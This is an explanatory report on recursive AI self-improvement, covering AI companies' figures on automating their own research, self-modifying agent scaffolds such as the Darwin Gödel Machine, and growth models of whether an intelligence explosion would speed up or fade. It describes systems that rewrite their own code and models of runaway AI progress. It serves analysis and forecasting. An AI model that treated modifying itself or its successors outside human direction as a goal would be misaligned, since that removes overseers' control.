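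People's attention now limits how fast the cycle can run. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which found that by August the agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something. If the agents' hours include this waiting, they did only about 1.2 hours of work for each hour an employee worked. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

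### Three things called self-improvement

People use "self-improving AI" for three different processes, and only the first involves a model that changes itself.

| What improves | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | It changes its own weights (the numbers set in training) or the code that runs it | Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine |
| The scaffold | AI rewrites the instructions, tools and control program around a fixed model | The Darwin Gödel Machine |
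| The next model | AI does research and engineering for the laboratory that trains it | Claude's work on later versions of Claude |

The purest version of the first process is the Gödel machine, which the German AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed more than twenty years ago. It would be able to rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are extremely hard to find in practice, so later systems test changes instead.

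Some experimental systems alter a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues mention one called GENOME, which applies a form of evolution to a small set of extra numbers attached to a model. Another, RISE, trains models to revise their own failed attempts. People designed both training methods, and the methods don't improve along with the model. Schlak reports that no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

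Changing the scaffold is easier, because it is ordinary software that a coding model can read and edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in May 2025, started with one simple coding agent. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, showed it examples of its failures and had it change its own code. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks and kept it if it still worked. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

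The language model inside the agent never changed. The gains came from changes such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and generating several solutions and choosing among them. Such changes help a model use the ability it already has, so the gains will eventually run out unless someone supplies a better model. There was some recursion, though, because improving an agent's code is itself a coding task. A version in which the agent that made the changes stayed the same throughout did worse.

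Later systems have tried to fix weaknesses in this search. An agent with a good score can have poor descendants, so the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how promising a whole line of descent is. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve with the agents, but in stages, so that the standard doesn't change constantly. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems they reviewed, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, still depend on outside benchmarks and human-written criteria.

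Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, belongs partly to the second process and partly to the third. A person gives it a program and an automatic way to score changes. Gemini models with fixed weights propose changes, and the best-scoring versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

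AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, also made one piece of the code used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. This is a feedback loop, since a Gemini model helped to train a later one, but the effect was small. The two percentages imply that the improved piece took up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that.

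In the third process, the model doing the work does not change, and the improvement appears in another model months later. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, credits the process with advances that let it train and run models with less compute. Most claims in 2026 that AI is building AI refer to this process.

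### "Always the first day at the job"

Bostrom's objection that models cannot learn on the job applies differently to each process. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the most detailed case for it. In an essay that appears on LessWrong as *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, he rates language models at about five out of ten on simple writing tasks that should suit them perfectly. He finds this impressive, but his main complaint is that they don't get better with practice. A user can keep rewriting the model's instructions, but Patel says this produces nothing close to a human employee's improvement.

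In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that training a model on each new skill is possible in principle but impractical. His example is recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on microscope slides. An AI researcher had called this a textbook problem that a company could easily train a model to solve. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own. Building a training process for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a human worker just learns them.

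This argument is strong for most workplaces, but an AI company is unusual. It owns the model, keeps detailed records of the work and knows how to turn those records into training data. It also does similar tasks thousands of times, such as finding out why a training run crashed, so a better method soon saves more time than it took to develop. The current model doesn't have to remember anything for the next one to benefit, because the company can record what was learned in its code, written instructions or training data.

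A human researcher who learns on Monday that an idea doesn't work can use that lesson on Tuesday. An AI agent can do something similar with written notes, but only for lessons that someone can put into words. A lesson that has to go through training may take months to reach the next model. A company could shorten this delay by retraining the model every week on recent work, but it would then have to check every week that the model hadn't picked up anything harmful.

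Bostrom's objection is strongest for research judgement. Researchers learn which ideas are worth trying by seeing their own ideas fail over many years. Many of the relevant situations occur only once, so there may be too few examples to train a model on, and it may take a year to find out whether a decision was right. The lack of continual learning is therefore a good reason to doubt that current models could run a laboratory alone, though it gives little reason to doubt that they are speeding up the work of people who run one.

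Some people at the AI companies expect continual learning to stop being a problem soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei as saying there is some evidence that it "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

### What the companies' numbers measure

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. Anthropic counted lines that reached production and that it could trace to Claude. This count is cautious because the tracing is incomplete and some of the other lines came from automatic code generators, not people. Company leaders had estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

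The newer figure is less clear. Anthropic's prospectus says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. Infobae notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a single edit or a set of edits, and doesn't say how much of the code reaches production without human changes. The company may have counted differently in May and September, so the two figures don't prove that the share rose.

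The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. From July to September, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the prospectus. If "typical" means the median, part of the jump could come from a few engineers who raise the average by each running many agents.

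These numbers are hard to interpret. If the volume of code per engineer is 45 times what it was in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times as much as each engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers who now spend their days reviewing Claude's work can't also be writing over four times as much code as before. Either Claude's share is well above 90%, other software writes much of the rest, or the two figures count different things.

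The change looks smaller when measured by its effect on people's work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disputes the estimate. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

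For its second measure, Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that models have improved quickly at one part of research. But it doesn't show how far a person would get in a week, and Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Companies have already optimised the code they use for their largest training runs, which is probably why AlphaEvolve's 1% gain was worth announcing.

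The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September, is meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a short instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. About two-thirds was therefore at AL3, under close human direction.

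Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Claude may rate Claude too generously, and people may not write down the small corrections they make. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If a quarter of the tasks were just below the AL4 cut-off in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all above it. However, a large improvement within AL3 wouldn't show up in the 26%.

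OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions a post from early September in which OpenAI gave an update on automating research. That month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

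Both companies gain from impressive numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the product that supposedly writes its software, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan. A company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, which is a reason to take the numbers seriously. But a vague figure is hard to prove false, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics.

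Anthropic's hiring and spending are harder to dismiss as advertising. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Each month since April, the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its spending on staff, not counting shares. Anthropic seems to need fewer beginners for each project, but its total workforce still grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

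Outsiders can't check most of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks, the main public evidence, may not reflect how much work companies automate. It proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That share would be harder to inflate than a count of lines of code, but it could also rise because computer chips had become more expensive.

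METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and had access to unreleased results between August and October, so it saw more than most outsiders can. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. METR found that fully autonomous contributions did not yet drive progress, but it saw signs that they could soon matter more.

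### Whether the loop has begun

The loop has begun in the weak sense. AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, and the successors are better at that work, as the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold on the same training-code task shows. This was hardly true in early 2025, when Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. The loop can exist in this sense whether or not each round brings a larger gain than the last.

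Self-improvement in the strong sense, in which AI systems improve themselves with little or no human direction, has not begun. People choose the problems, write most of the scoring rules and decide what to train. If Anthropic's staff stopped work tomorrow, the agents would soon stall because they need answers from people. Without the agents, the staff would be much slower but could still build a model, as they did in 2023.

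Zhang and colleagues use a definition by Yampolskiy that falls between these two. He counts self-improvement as strong when a system gets better at improving itself, and as weak when it only gets better at its tasks. They find that almost all the systems they reviewed show only weak self-improvement, and that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. An AI company as a whole comes closer to strong self-improvement, because its research tools improve with every model. But the company includes thousands of people, and nobody has shown that it would keep getting better at research without them.

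Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Der Spiegel in July that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such AI, so he has an incentive to be optimistic about the date.

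## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

AI systems now help build better AI systems, but that alone doesn't make progress accelerate. A better system contributes more research to the next one, while each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion compare these effects using an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

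### The growth model

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company's AI software gets out of a fixed amount of compute. If a better training method halves the compute needed for the same result, A doubles. Let R stand for research input, the effort that goes into finding such improvements. In Jones's model, A grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is growth as a proportion of the current level, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up as research effort increases. When λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 0.4, a team of constant size makes progress only about 76% as fast once A has doubled.

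A company that relies on people therefore has to keep hiring just to keep its growth rate steady. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to

A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of A increases as A rises. If they are equal, A grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When r is above 1, doubling the research produces more than one doubling of efficiency, so the improved software supplies more than enough extra research for the next doubling.

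The table shows three examples in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| λ and β | r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.67 | 6.9 months | 7.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

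In the top row, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. At that point the model diverges, meaning A becomes infinite. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Efficiency keeps rising, but a thousandfold gain takes ten years, compared with three in the top row.

An estimate of r indicates whether self-improvement speeds up or fades, but not how quickly, which depends on λ − β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but the model takes 90 months to diverge.

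The early doublings also look much alike whether the loop is speeding up or fading. A company whose efficiency doubled in six months and then in a little over five could easily attribute the difference to luck. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder and works like k in a nuclear chain reaction. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because a company is buying more chips and hiring more people.

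### Why the curve never reaches infinity

The equation assumes that every gain, however small, immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In a real laboratory, someone or something has to find the improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that it decides whether growth can diverge at all. (He uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the top row of the table, so his r and the one used here are different numbers.)

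If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, and four finite gains can't multiply to infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If successive generations multiplied A by 2, 3, 4 and 5, it would be 120 times as large by the end of the year, and the next year's gains would be larger still.

To diverge, the loop must complete infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. Generation times that halve at each step, as in Solomonoff's argument, shrink fast enough. Ord shows that a loop with fast enough generations diverges even if each one adds less than the last, provided the total gain has no upper limit. If the generation time shrinks too slowly, the loop never diverges, however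 large its gains.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but those gains would soon run out. A better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while machines take over from people, then settle into a new, much faster exponential, and finally flatten near some ceiling. The ceiling might come from the chips, the use of neural networks or a lack of training data, and it could be far below the limits of intelligence.

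None of this makes an intelligence explosion harmless or unimportant. In the top row of the table, efficiency has already risen a thousandfold by month 35, almost a year before the divergence. The practical effect depends on how many doublings a laboratory gets before it meets one of these limits.

Ord's result undermines some evidence that people might offer for a mathematical singularity. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every future date. Ord concludes that nobody can tell from a finite stretch of growth whether a process would eventually diverge. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

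An infinite score on some measures is also less impressive than it sounds. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in a thousand. A system that gets every task right has an infinite time between failures, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, but such a system might still be unable to learn on the job.

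### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but r can be calculated from two growth rates. If progress is steady, the extra research a company puts in exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, based on data up to 2024, and that research input also triples, since both staff and chips at the leading companies have grown about that fast. This puts r at 1, exactly on the boundary.

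The result depends heavily on which efficiency estimate they choose. They cite several others, and the last column below shows what each would imply if research input still triples every year. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
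| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the figure they use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth of research input is also uncertain. Companies publish their total headcount but not how many employees do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the work of these models became a large part of its research effort, R would grow much faster than threefold a year, and the same progress in efficiency would imply a lower r.

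Other researchers have also disagreed about whether self-improvement would speed up or fade. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that the loop was powerful enough to overcome diminishing returns. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, on the same chips. Ege Erdil and two colleagues examined the question in several areas of software in 2024. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) summarize that work as finding that such a speed-up is possible, but that the evidence is imperfect and mixed.

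All these estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research. They apply to an automated laboratory only if AI research has the same effect as an equal amount of human research.

### When AI does only part of the work

The basic model assumes that AI does all the research. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed, then

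speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | No limit on AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When AI does half the work, making it faster soon stops helping much, because the other half still takes as long as before. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the maximum overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so the last few per cent matter most. A self-improvement loop could therefore look weak for years and then strengthen quickly as automation nears completion.

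Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI R&D in August. If that 26% of the work took no time and nothing else got faster, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect may well be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this limit into the growth model. He objects that Jones's equation treats all research effort as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

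An intelligence explosion needs progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of automated researchers wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks and gains no researchers. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and whether self-improvement speeds up depends on the lower of the two.

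Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above 1, but their 95% intervals, 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, extend below it. When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, while 85% did in the fifth with the fastest.

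The capability figure is less certain than it looks because Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons and an assumption about how many research tasks are longer than any given length. A 50% time horizon may exaggerate how much research AI can take over.

He also assumes that a laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another. Because of this assumption, his formula allows research to go about 370 times as fast with 90% of tasks automated and unlimited efficiency, whereas the formula above allows 10 times. If laboratories had to do the tasks in fixed proportions, his capability returns would drop from 3.45 to about 1.3, other things being equal.

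### Whether experiments need too much compute

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A million AI researchers with a million ideas can't test them all if the laboratory has chips for only a hundred experiments. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a CES function, which stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, it is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

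F is the effective research input, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. The elasticity σ describes how easily one can replace the other. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that F is 1, and then labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and F can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles the research input. With 0.8, the cap is 16 times the starting level. With an elasticity of 1, there is no cap, and a hundredfold increase in labour raises research input tenfold.

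Limited compute can stop a loop from speeding up even where there is no cap. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research input by only about 1.4. The example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 then no longer diverges, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. Growth would speed up only if r exceeded 2.

Growth speeds up at a given moment if r multiplied by labour's contribution is greater than 1. Labour's contribution is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. As AI researchers multiply on fixed compute, labour's contribution falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. A loop could therefore accelerate at first and fade later, or do the reverse. According to Whitfill and Wu, if the elasticity is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion in the long run. If the elasticity is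 below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. In that case a fixed team of people could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is based on how companies responded when compute got cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can easily replace people with compute should then buy much more compute per employee. The estimate, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, was 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a serious bottleneck.

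They then assumed that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run rather than its total compute, since researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as frontier models grow. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

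The two estimates point in opposite directions because compute became much cheaper while an experiment at the frontier became more expensive. Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio from a report on OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, which the second estimate needs to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

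Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI who say they know of no good estimate of how far ideas and experiments depend on each other. They lean towards expecting a bottleneck, because labour and other inputs are often hard to substitute for each other elsewhere in the economy. But an AI company might be unusual, because better researchers can choose which experiments to run, or learn from smaller ones. Past data can't show how much this would help, since no company has yet had a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips.

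### A rough test of today's loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the elasticity by asking how much more research a company gets done when its model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This increase already reflects any bottleneck. In past data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if 4.5 points are enough to double the research effort, which is about 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, Anthropic would have had to get about 15% more research done by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

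The increase so far seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. This figure is probably exaggerated and still falls short of 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

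This is a sensible test, but the conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points would have brought 19%, above the threshold. But if AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, as Redwood Research guesses, the gain would be less than 3% a point. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

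The threshold depends on r. If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial and lengthy acceleration.

### Gains that run out

A loop can pass this test for a while and then stall. Suppose that two parts of a training run each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part more efficient can cut the total compute by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a burst of acceleration that ends when the part AI can't improve accounts for most of the compute. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

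Agents may also exhaust the easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. A robot with a short reach soon clears the lower branches, and a hundred more like it would then find no apples within reach. Picking the rest requires a robot with a longer reach, which in AI research means a better model.

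METR tested AI models on a public project in which contributors try to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. From interviews, METR estimated that each further 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours, or around $2,500 of labour, and that most of that time goes into ideas that fail. According to The Decoder, six AI models then tried to improve on a heavily optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. They found some gains cheaply, but spending more than the low thousands of dollars on a run brought almost no further improvement.

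This suggests that a company can't yet set off an intelligence explosion just by running more copies of its current model. It is weaker evidence about a sequence of improving models, each of which might find ideas that the last one missed. A small model that many people have already optimised also has unusually few easy improvements left.

Some improvements may only help in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms have improved much faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm achieves nothing until the company has enough compute to use it, so a self-improvement loop on fixed chips would stall no matter how many ideas the AI researchers produced. But the pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies expected to have more compute each year and had little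 reason to search for methods that work best on a fixed amount. A laboratory that couldn't get more chips might look for such methods and find them.

The loop could also keep accelerating without producing a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think progress might stay concentrated in work that a computer can check easily, such as code and mathematics, while abilities like research taste improve more slowly.

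### Davidson's three stages

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. Models with higher ECI scores provide more research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the next model's score. The loop strengthens only if an initial gain leads to a larger one after all three stages, so a weak stage can cancel out a strong one.

An invented example shows how they combine. Suppose one extra point gives a company 20% more research labour. Because compute is scarce, this adds only about 10% to its total research effort. If r is 1 and a doubling of efficiency is worth 4.5 points, the extra effort eventually raises the score by about 0.6 of a point. Each later round adds about 0.6 times as much as the one before, so the original point eventually leads to a total gain of about two and a half points. If a point brought 44% more labour instead, each round would add about 1.2 times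 as much as the last, and the gains would keep growing.

Davidson revised his view of each stage in *Updates from METR report* (12 November 2026), after METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. His largest revision was to the step from better models to more research labour, which he now considers much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in the ECI had brought a large increase in labour.

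Davidson also raised his estimate of how much labour adds to total research effort, because progress had roughly doubled in speed although the growth of compute had not accelerated. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which imply that extra labour should have made little difference. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, doubling research input would already have required unlimited labour. But with an elasticity of 0.8, a bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson considers that version the most plausible. He also thinks that much progress may depend on algorithms that work only at larger scales, although METR had reported no foreseeable bottlenecks.

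He revised his view of the step from research effort to better models the least. Progress has sped up recently partly because it became easier, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that succeed, so research looks a little more productive than he had thought. He points out that the less someone attributes the faster progress to AI labour, the more they should revise their view of this step.

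But the same reasoning weakens his case against bottlenecks. If reinforcement learning produced part of the doubling in the speed of progress, extra labour didn't produce all of it, and a lower cap on what labour can do would still fit the evidence. So the doubling can't fully support both revisions.

Davidson now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an explosion would follow. He writes that it "still could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think people could handle that either.

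## Whether AI progress has accelerated, and how much AI has caused

Davidson revised his estimates in November because METR had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding is about acceleration, a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Most figures that companies publish measure uplift, which is how much more people get done with AI than without it. A large uplift may bring only a small acceleration, and progress can speed up with hardly any uplift, as it seems to have done in 2024.

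### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is little use for measuring a long trend, because models master it within a few years. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It treats each model as having a single level of ability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

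score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. A model rated 140 scores 50%, a model rated 150 scores 88%, a model rated 160 scores 98.2% and a model rated 170 scores 99.8%. On a 50-question test, the difference between 160 and 170 is less than one correct answer. The ratings of the newest models therefore depend on the few benchmarks where their scores aren't already close to 100%.

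An index like this ranks models fairly well, but a change in its slope is harder to interpret. A one-point gain near 160 equals a one-point gain near 130 only if the assumed shape of the curve is right. If it is wrong, a straight line on the chart could hide an acceleration, or a bend could appear where there was none. The individual ratings are also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, and the best models take about half a year to gain that much. A search of noisy data for the date when the slope changes most will also find one whether or not anything happened then.

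The choice of benchmarks also affects measured progress, especially for Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one dimension captures most of the variation in models' scores, but that a weaker second pattern separates Claude models from OpenAI's. Two indices built from different tests can therefore show Claude improving at different rates, even if both measure general ability well.

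### The bend of 2024

Epoch's public series shows one clear change of pace. These are some of the models that held the highest score when they came out.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates that the best score has since grown about 90% faster, at around 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before then. But a line drawn from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo rises only 1.3 points a year, because GPT-4 was so far ahead in 2023 that the top score barely moved for a year. Compared with that rate, progress has sped up more than tenfold. The size of a measured acceleration can therefore depend more on the period chosen for comparison than on recent progress.

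The pace of AI progress has been roughly steady since 2024. Using data to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the ratings are too imprecise for that difference to be meaningful.

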